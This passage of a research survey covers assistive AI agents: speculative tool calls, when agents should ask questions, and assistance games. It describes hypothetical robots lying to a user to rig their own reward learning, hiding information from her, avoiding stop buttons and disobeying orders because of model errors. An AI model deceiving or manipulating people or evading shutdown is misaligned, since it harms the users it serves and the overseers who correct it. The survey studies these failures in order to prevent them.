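Guesses can also improve with practice. In *Speculate with Memory* (2026), a system that remembered earlier household tasks in a text-based simulation raised its estimated time saving from about 28% to over 50% within 120 tasks.

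An agent can even begin before a person has finished speaking. In *Speculative Interaction Agents*, Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026) feed a spoken request to the model piece by piece. The model starts lookups based on the first words and changes or cancels them if the rest of the sentence requires it. This made agents based on large commercial models 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast, with a small loss of accuracy.

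### Drafting, searching and buying

All these methods need early steps that the system can discard. Hooper and colleagues divide tools by hand into those that only read information and those that change something. The read-only tools can run immediately. The others wait for a commit point, when the person has finished speaking and the model has stopped revising its calls. The agent can draft an email early but can't send it until the commit point.

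Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *SPECMEM* that the safety of an early call depends on whether it could have an effect on the outside world that nobody can undo. Engineers often test whether a call is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. That is the wrong test here, because deleting a file is idempotent, but deleting the wrong file is still a loss.

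They compared three rules in a simulation with 400 tool calls per run. About 45% of the calls went to risky tools, such as those that transfer money. The system guessed each call by copying the user's last call to the same tool.

| Rule for guessed calls | Wrong irreversible actions | Early calls that did no such harm |
|---|---|---|
| run all of them early | 124 | 255 |
| run risky ones early only if confident | 40 | 244 |
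| never run risky ones early | 0 | 214 |

The zero follows from the rule itself. The useful results are that a confidence threshold let through 40 mistakes and that the strict rule made about 41 correct risky calls wait. Confidence was a poor guide because it measured how closely a new request resembled an old one, and a request to pay a different person can look almost identical.

If starting a payment early saves 1 and a wrong payment loses 1,000, the threshold from the pie example, s/(s + w), is about 0.1%. The chance of error has to be below that for an early start to be worthwhile, and a similarity score can't establish that it is.

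Even a search that only reads information can be hard to undo. In *Ghost Tool Calls*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who asks about the penalty for ending a lease early. An agent that works ahead might look up tenancy law, available flats and interest rates on personal loans. It uses only the tenancy law result, but the companies that received the other searches now have a record suggesting that she may move out and need money.

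In 30 constructed tasks, the researchers asked a language model to infer a sensitive fact about the user from the searches an outside company would see. It succeeded 44% of the time when the agent made only the searches it needed, and 97% when the agent also searched ahead. Limiting the agent to read-only tools, as Hooper and colleagues do, left the figure at 97%. Rewording sensitive searches in general terms lowered it to 53%, and running them on a local substitute lowered it to 42%. An agent that works ahead on the user's own computer therefore reveals much less that it can't take back than one that sends its guesses to other companies.

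### Asking while the work continues

When an agent lacks information that only the person has, it can stop and ask, guess and carry on, or ask and keep working. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying how agents behave, distinguishes agents that ask and wait from agents that ask but deliver something that depends on the answer before they hear back. An agent that makes a pie crust, asks which filling the person wants and leaves the filling out would count as waiting, even though it has done the work that doesn't depend on the answer.

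It can be better for an agent to ask sooner when it has other work to do. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove this in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* for an agent that can search for a missing detail or ask a person. In their example, an agent buying supplies for a manager doesn't know the longest delivery time she will accept.

Suppose there is an even chance that earlier orders contain the answer, and one search will settle whether they do. In each period, the agent can search or do one unit of other work, and the manager is available with probability 0.5. Each period until the job is finished costs 1, a search costs 0.1, sending a question costs 1, and the manager's answer costs another 1. An agent that has asked can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The expected costs are:

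| Work the agent can do without the answer | Search first | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| one unit, such as comparing prices | 3.60 | 3.55 |

The agent should search before asking the manager if it has nothing else to do. But if it also has prices to compare, it should ask at once, because her answer may arrive while it does that work, which it has to do anyway. The chance that she has to answer then rises from 50% to 75%, so asking fewer questions doesn't necessarily make an agent better.

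When several agents share one manager, each question can delay the others. Wang and colleagues designed a rule for when to ask that estimates these delays for each pair of tasks. In 864 synthetic cases, it cut total cost by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes as a real agent works. They removed a detail from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at a fixed point during the work. The detail was often the goal (what to deliver) or the input (which data to use). The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

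| When the detail arrives | Tool tasks: goal | Tool tasks: input | Code repair: goal | Code repair: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in the instructions | 80 | 57 | 83 | 83 |
| 10% of the way | 78 | 46 | 86 | 100 |
| 50% of the way | 44 | 36 | 67 | 79 |
| 90% of the way | 39 | 25 | 71 | 75 |
| never | 40 | 33 | 46 | 63 |

In the tool tasks, learning the goal halfway through was hardly better than never learning it. Gulati and colleagues conclude that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. That fits the results for late answers about input in the tool tasks, but in code repair even the latest answers helped. Each percentage comes from 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

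These agents could not ask questions and had no reason to expect the extra message, so, like the rerun pipeline, they planned as if their current estimate were final. An agent that expected an answer could have started with steps that suit any goal, and a late answer might then have done less harm. The experiment therefore shows how much agents lose by committing early, but not how much they would lose if they prepared for the answer.

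In a separate test on simulated office tasks, three models released in the second half of 2025 were free to ask questions. Each worked through 100 sessions.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Questions in total | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 89 | 43% of the way |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 23 | 50% of the way |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0 | – |

GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude. Gulati and colleagues argue that both models asked about goals too late. But the steep early decline in the benefit of learning the goal comes mainly from the tool tasks. In the office tasks, where the researchers observed the models' questions, learning the goal made no reliable difference at any point.

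Choosing what to ask is also difficult. *CONTRA* (2026) warns that a coding agent may silently adopt one reading of an unclear request and build on it. In its comparison, methods that let the model decide whether to ask often missed necessary questions. Another method asked questions when several draft programs behaved differently, but many of these questions were unnecessary. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies which missing details matter most in 700 software tasks, but its agent asks all its questions before writing code, as in a learn-then-act pipeline.

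### Does the model plan on the answer?

In most of these systems, people wrote the plan that depends on later feedback into the software around the model. For the competition problems, Lin and colleagues tell the model in the prompt that the rest of the problem will come later. A fixed algorithm in Speculative Actions launches the guesses and discards the wrong ones. Hooper and colleagues' software holds back a risky call even if the model issues it early. Similarly, the rerun pipeline's learning stage runs when Alice gets home because someone scheduled it for that hour.

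Hooper and colleagues also trained two small models on synthetic examples of agents that think and act while a request is still coming in. The training made the models 1.6 to 2.2 times as fast. These models have learned some of the behaviour themselves, but they could reproduce the examples without estimating the value of the rest of the request.

Shah sees this as the main obstacle to building assistance into systems made by large-scale deep learning. Training searches for a program that scores well, and the system later acts by running that program. To behave as an assistant in every situation, the program itself would have to stay uncertain about what people want and use their behaviour to learn more. But training only constrains what the program does on the training examples. Many programs would behave identically on those examples, and only some of them reason in this way. Shah is more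 hopeful about assistance for systems that plan or search explicitly.

AssistanceZero shows that planning and habit aren't always clearly distinct. After training, it could act without search because its network had learned the results of planning, at least for houses like those in its training. The distinction would matter in unfamiliar situations, where a habit may no longer work.

One way to test for the difference is to change only whether an answer is coming. In the pie example, the robot should make a plain crust if Alice will answer. If she can't and it has to guess, it should make the cheddar crust, which suits only an apple pie. A model that has only learned to do the safe part and then ask would make the plain crust both times.

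For a coding agent, the equivalent of the cheddar crust could be a design that suits the most likely request but would be slow to change. Researchers could give the agent the same unclear task twice, once with a user who will reply in an hour and once with a user who can't be reached, and compare its first steps. Gulati and colleagues note that agents may plan differently when they know they can't ask, but their experiments did not compare the two conditions on the same tasks.

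## When the expected answer is wrong or of the robot's own making

The plan to make a crust and then ask assumes that Alice's answer will be a good guide to what she wants. In the pie examples so far, nothing the robot did could change that answer, but real people are easier to influence. In the robot arm studies, people steered differently once the arm began to help, and a robot that talks to Alice might change her answer with one sentence.

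### A false report about the cherries

Suppose Alice is equally likely to want an apple pie or a cherry pie. The right pie is worth 10 to her and the wrong one 4, and a cherry pie costs 1 more to make. The robot can ask her honestly. It can also tell her, falsely, that only apples are left, after which she always answers "apple". The result depends on how the designers score the robot:

| The robot's score depends on | Honest question | Lie, then question |
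|---|---|---|
| what Alice wants | 9.5 | 7 |
| what Alice answers | 9.5 | 10 |

If the robot asks honestly, it serves the right pie, which is worth 10 to her when she wants apple and 9 when she wants cherry. If it lies, it bakes an apple pie, which is worth 10 to her when she wants apple but only 4 when she wants cherry. But a robot that gets 10 for matching her answer scores 10 every time it lies, because the lie guarantees an answer that is easy to match.

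A robot scored by what Alice wants has no reason to lie. It knows that after the lie she will say "apple" whichever pie she wants, so Bayes' rule multiplies both probabilities by 1 and its belief stays at one half. By lying, it loses an answer worth 2.5 and ends up no better off than if it had never asked. More generally, the robot can't expect any action to shift its belief in a chosen direction, because its possible updated beliefs average out to its current one. If the robot were instead scored by what Alice answers, lying would help it, because her answer would set the target and the lie would move that target to the cheaper pie.

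The protection depends on an accurate model of Alice. Suppose the robot is scored by what she wants but wrongly believes that she would name her favourite even after hearing that only apples are left. It then expects 9.5 whether or not it lies, so it would lie to save even a tiny amount of effort, and Alice would get 7.

### How an agent can rig its own learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a reward function while they are already maximising it. Let h be everything the agent has done and seen by the end, and let P(R | h) be the probability that its learning rule then gives to reward function R. The rule is "unriggable" if, from any point onwards, the average

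Σ_h P(h | policy) · Σ_R P(R | h) · R

is the same for every policy. Otherwise the agent can rig it. In the pie example, the rule "adopt whatever Alice answers" fails this test, because the average is an even mix of the two reward functions after an honest question and pure apple after the lie.

Stuart Armstrong and his co-authors illustrate the danger with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Suppose asking the mother also reduces the reward by 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because a reward of 9 is more than 1. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 under either reward function. Making the pie crust early dominates waiting, but here the agent chooses a dominated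 option. Armstrong and his co-authors prove that an agent with an unriggable rule never makes a choice that is certain to be worse under every reward function. If an agent can rig its rule, some relabelling of the reward functions will lead it to make such a choice.

The researchers then trained agents in a small grid containing both parents, some money and a stethoscope. They treated the mother's answer as the correct one and deducted 0.1 for each step.

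| What the parents would say | What the agent learned to do | Score by its own rule | True score | Score of a repaired agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | ask the mother, though it knew her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| each equally likely to say either | ask the father, who was closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

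In the middle row, the agent's rule counted both careers as equally likely until it asked. Asking would have replaced half of 10 with all of 1, so the agent didn't ask. The rule in the last row is unriggable, since both parents are equally likely to say "banker", but the agent still chose whose answer would count. Armstrong and colleagues exclude this too with a stricter condition, "uninfluenceable", under which facts about the world determine the reward function and the agent can only discover them.

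The repaired agent meets this condition. Its goal is whatever the parents would have told it if it had followed a fixed default policy, which here was to go straight to the mother. For Alice's robot, the goal could be the pie she would have named if asked honestly. Lying wouldn't change that goal, so the robot would again score 7 for the lie.

The repair requires designers to choose the default and define what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues also expect that an agent could rig almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, which makes it hard to leave people free to correct the robot later.

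### Where the prior comes from

Shah replied to Armstrong that a robot with an optimal policy for an assistance game will not rig its learning relative to that game's prior. The robot cannot change θ in such a game, so the robot scored by what Alice wants gains nothing from the lie. Shah did not claim that writing down an assistance game makes a system safe.

Armstrong agreed that there is no rigging if the prior and the update rule concern facts beyond the robot's influence. But some rules only appear to meet this condition. His example is a robot that starts with even odds on "cake" and "death" and updates according to what its programmer says. The robot could trick or bribe the programmer into naming whichever is easier to produce.

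He also pointed out that a legitimate reward function can produce the same behaviour as rigging. If a machine knows an operation would help a patient but can't operate without consent, it has a reason to talk the patient into consenting. Similarly, if Alice cared only about getting whatever she names, the lie about the cherries would serve her best. The robot can't tell from her answers alone whether she is that kind of person. It needs an assumption about how people's behaviour relates to their preferences.

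Armstrong's harder example is heroin. Someone might refuse it if asked, but want more after a machine forced her to take it. A robot that assumes people always know and pursue what they want could explain both reactions with a single reward function, under which heroin is good for her if she is forced to take it first. The robot would then have a reason to force her. Shah agreed that updating on all reward functions under an assumption of rationality would be very strange and probably unsafe.

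Shah and Armstrong therefore disagree less than they first seem to. Shah describes what an optimal robot does once it has a prior and a model of the person, while Armstrong worries about how designers could get that prior and model right. In Alice's case, the robot needs to know that a false report changes her answer, and it should allow that she may mind being lied to.

### When hiding something helps

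Even a robot that shares Alice's goals may sometimes do better by limiting what she sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which neither player sees everything. It defines observation interference as taking an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the reward.

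An assistant often does best by being open with the person it helps. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, an assistant installs software on a machine that keeps no log, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if the software works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she should do nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, she can run the experiment only after a successful installation, which raises the average to 0.5. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, even though the log reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person observes, provided she responds optimally.

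An assistant that knows something the person doesn't may need to hide some of what she would otherwise see. Suppose she sees ten available versions of a program, of which four are compatible with her other software, but only the assistant knows which. If she picks at random, she succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant hides the six incompatible versions, she always succeeds. If she knows why versions are missing, she also learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that when information is judged in this broader sense, with the person knowing the assistant's whole policy, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which the assistant never withholds any. The assistant also has no need to hide anything if it can tell her which versions work without penalty or misunderstanding.

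An assistant can also interfere to get feedback. In another example, a person chooses between two computers, both with ordinary processors. She has a weak preference between processor brands. She also strongly prefers either ordinary or graphics processors, but the assistant doesn't know which. The assistant will later choose a computer for her. If it makes one of the two look as if it has a graphics processor, her choice reveals her strong preference, though she may end up with the brand she likes less.

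This comes close to the lie about the cherries, but here the assistant gains information from the false impression and will use it on her behalf. The trick is its best response only because she picks whatever looks better at the time and has no other way to tell it what she likes. If she could state her preferences, it wouldn't need the trick. Emmons and colleagues note that asking before every decision could become a burden, though one question about processors would be enough here.

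In their remaining case, a person who makes mistakes chooses between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A short summary tells her which is better, while the full manual also tells her by how much. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she earns 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. She earns less with the manual because it shows her when the difference is only 1, and in those cases she picks the worse setting 27% of the time.

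In a simulation with five products, an assistant and a person had different information about the products, and the assistant could hide products from her. If it had no private information, every product it hid lowered the average reward. The more it knew that she didn't, the more hiding products helped, up to a point. If she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, which meant choosing for her. An assistant that underestimates a person's judgment could therefore take over decisions she would have made well.

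Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, if less certain, beliefs. Alice, however, does not know that the robot lies about the fruit, so she ends up with a false belief. Emmons and colleagues suggest that a future system could show users when it is hiding something and let them override that choice.

### Good under every reward on the list

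An honest robot can still cause harm if the true reward function is not among those it considers. Making the crust early dominates waiting only for the values of θ that the robot considers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how badly this can go wrong because of a single programming error. A robot chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, but a sign error in the robot's code makes it compute 2 + 52θ.

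| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| safe action | 1 | 1 |
| risky action, as the robot calculates it | 2 | 54 |
| risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |

To the robot, the risky action seems to dominate the safe one, so learning θ would not change its choice and it has no reason to wait for an answer. In Carey's example, one robot in ten has the error, so the loss of 50 occurs 5% of the time and lowers the average by 2.5. The other cases can add at most 1.9, so the average result is negative whatever the person tells the robot to do.

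A stop button doesn't help if the robot treats an order to stop as more evidence about θ. If designers hard-code the robot to stop when ordered, the person can order the safe action first and stop the robot if it ignores her, which gives an average result of 0.9. But if a faulty robot can avoid the places where people can stop it, it will. Carey also considers a robot that gets as much reward for shutting down as it expected from continuing. This robot accepts being stopped if avoiding the button would slightly reduce its reward, but avoids the button if doing so would slightly increase its reward. He recommends a small, separately checked shutdown module that works even when the rest of the program contains serious errors.

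*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines the same problem for everyday orders. A person gives an order at each step, and the robot infers θ from her orders and decides whether to follow the latest one. With a correct model, this robot does better than one that always obeys, because people sometimes give bad orders. But it follows an order only if some θ on its list would make that order the best choice.

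Suppose a robot on a track can move back, stop or move forward, and it believes these are worth −x, 0 and x to the person, for some unknown x. Moving forward is best if x is positive, and moving back is best if x is negative. The robot's beliefs rule out stopping being better than both, so it has no reason to obey an order to stop. It might obey if it also considered the possibility that the person wants it to stay where it is.

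Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, and can do worse than a robot that always obeys. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more, and still does better than one that always obeys. They therefore recommend erring toward too many features. The same advice applies to preparation, because adding a possible θ to the list can never make another action dominate waiting, and it may reveal that an action the robot treated as safe isn't.

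They also suggest a way to detect missing features. A robot that adopts whichever θ makes the person's orders most likely should nearly always follow her first order. If it often concludes that it should disobey that order, its model is probably missing features, and it should defer to her. A robot that chooses θ this way also behaves correctly if it has misjudged how often she makes mistakes.

A check on the robot's predictions can miss other errors. In a related proposal that Carey discusses, a robot obeys for a while and then acts on its own if its model has predicted the orders well. He imagines a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one and the robot predicts this perfectly, but once it acts alone, it always carries out the bad one.

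### Misreading a person, and advice she can reject

The robot can also be wrong about how much an answer will reveal. In the block-building task, the literal robot stayed unsure of the person's goal after she placed a block at the side. If it had counted on knowing her goal by then, its plan would have been too optimistic. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that a literal robot faces this uncertainty whenever all the best actions for one goal are also best for another, even if the person never makes a mistake.

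People also have habits that look like preferences. In De Peuter and Kaski (2022), *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems*, an assistant infers a person's reward function and her biases at the same time. It suggests actions, and she decides whether to take them. In one test, simulated people planned a day trip from a list of 100 sights. About half of them wouldn't consider adding any sight more than 500 metres from their current route. When such a person rejects a distant sight, an assistant that doesn't know about the habit may conclude that she isn't interested in it. After 11 interactions, an assistant that inferred who had the habit did significantly better than versions that assumed everyone or no one had it.

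In another test, simulated managers who overestimated or underestimated demand had to keep three products in stock.

| Who made the decisions | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| the manager alone | 123.7 |
| an assistant, after watching the manager for ten steps | 165.6 |
| the manager, with advice | 185.5 |
| an assistant that knew the true reward function | 187.6 |

The assistant that watched first and then took over is a learn-then-act pipeline. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of the advantage of advice to the manager's ability to ignore bad suggestions. This offers some protection against gaps in the list of reward functions, since she can reject a plan that harms something the assistant never considered, but it doesn't help if her biases lead her to accept bad advice. De Peuter and Kaski tested the method only with simulated people whose behaviour fitted the assistant's general model,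 so it may do less well with real people.

They also warn that an assistant with a highly accurate model of a person could exploit her biases to weaken her control. If Alice's robot is scored on what she wants, it can use such a model to recognize that an answer after the lie is worthless, but a robot scored on what she answers can use it to work out which lie will succeed.

### When Alice doesn't yet know what she likes

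So far Alice has known which pie she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. In the assistive version, the person suggests a machine, the robot decides which one to play, and the person sees the payout. The robot sees only her suggestions.

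If a person already knows the best machine and suggests it most often, the robot can play her most frequent suggestion, and its total expected loss stays finite however long they play. The same rule can fail permanently if she is still learning. Suppose Alice knows that apple pie pleases her on six evenings out of ten. She has never tried cherry pie, which would please her on eight. When she first tries it, there is a one in five chance that it disappoints her. If it does, she asks for apple every evening afterwards, and a robot that serves her most frequent request never gives her cherry pie again, so she misses an average of two good evenings in every ten.

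Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can prevent this for someone who usually asks for whatever she has liked best so far. The robot occasionally serves each option regardless of her request, often enough for her to learn but less and less over time. As she eats more cherry pie, her requests become a better guide to what she likes.

They also trained robots to help five kinds of simulated learner over 50 rounds with four options. Each success earned a reward of 1. The table shows how much the robot added to the total reward the learner earned alone.

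| How the person learns | Robot has the right model | Robot assumes she already knows |
|---|---|---|
| picks the best so far, with occasional random tries | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| repeats a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| picks each option as often as she thinks it is best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| follows a noisy model of human choice | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| follows a near-optimal strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

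When the robot assumed that a learner already knew her preferences, its help was worse than no help in all cases but one. Even with the right model, the robot slightly hurt the near-optimal learner. Chan and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training, since the robot could have matched her unaided performance by copying her.

The learner who switches after every failure does poorly alone because she keeps abandoning good options. But the robot can tell for certain from her next suggestion whether the last round succeeded, so it can do the learning for both of them. With its help, she lost only 3.5 points compared with always playing the best option, close to the 3.2 lost by the best learner without help. How well a person can do with an assistant therefore depends partly on how much her behaviour reveals about her experiences.

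In another version, the robot chose at each step whether to act itself or let the person act. It learned to try all the options first so that she could find out what they were like, then watch what she picked, then stick with the option that seemed best. A robot trained to help someone who already knew the best option skipped the trials. Trying the options early is another way to plan on future feedback, because it makes the person's later choices better evidence of what she wants. Chan and colleagues simulated people with simple learning rules, so the results show that the robot's model of how people learn matters, but not which model it should use at home.

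In the bandit, each option's average payout is fixed, so trying it can only reveal what the person likes, whereas in life it may also change what she likes. Armstrong imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of strawberries but would come to love them after a few tries. It seems fine for a machine to encourage her gently. But the same reasoning would allow it to introduce her to heroin, so designers need a way to distinguish these kinds of influence. Shah agreed that assistance games don't come close to addressing this challenge. If Alice's robot bakes a cherry pie once a month and she starts asking for cherry, it can't tell from her requests whether she has discovered a taste she always had or acquired one from its baking.
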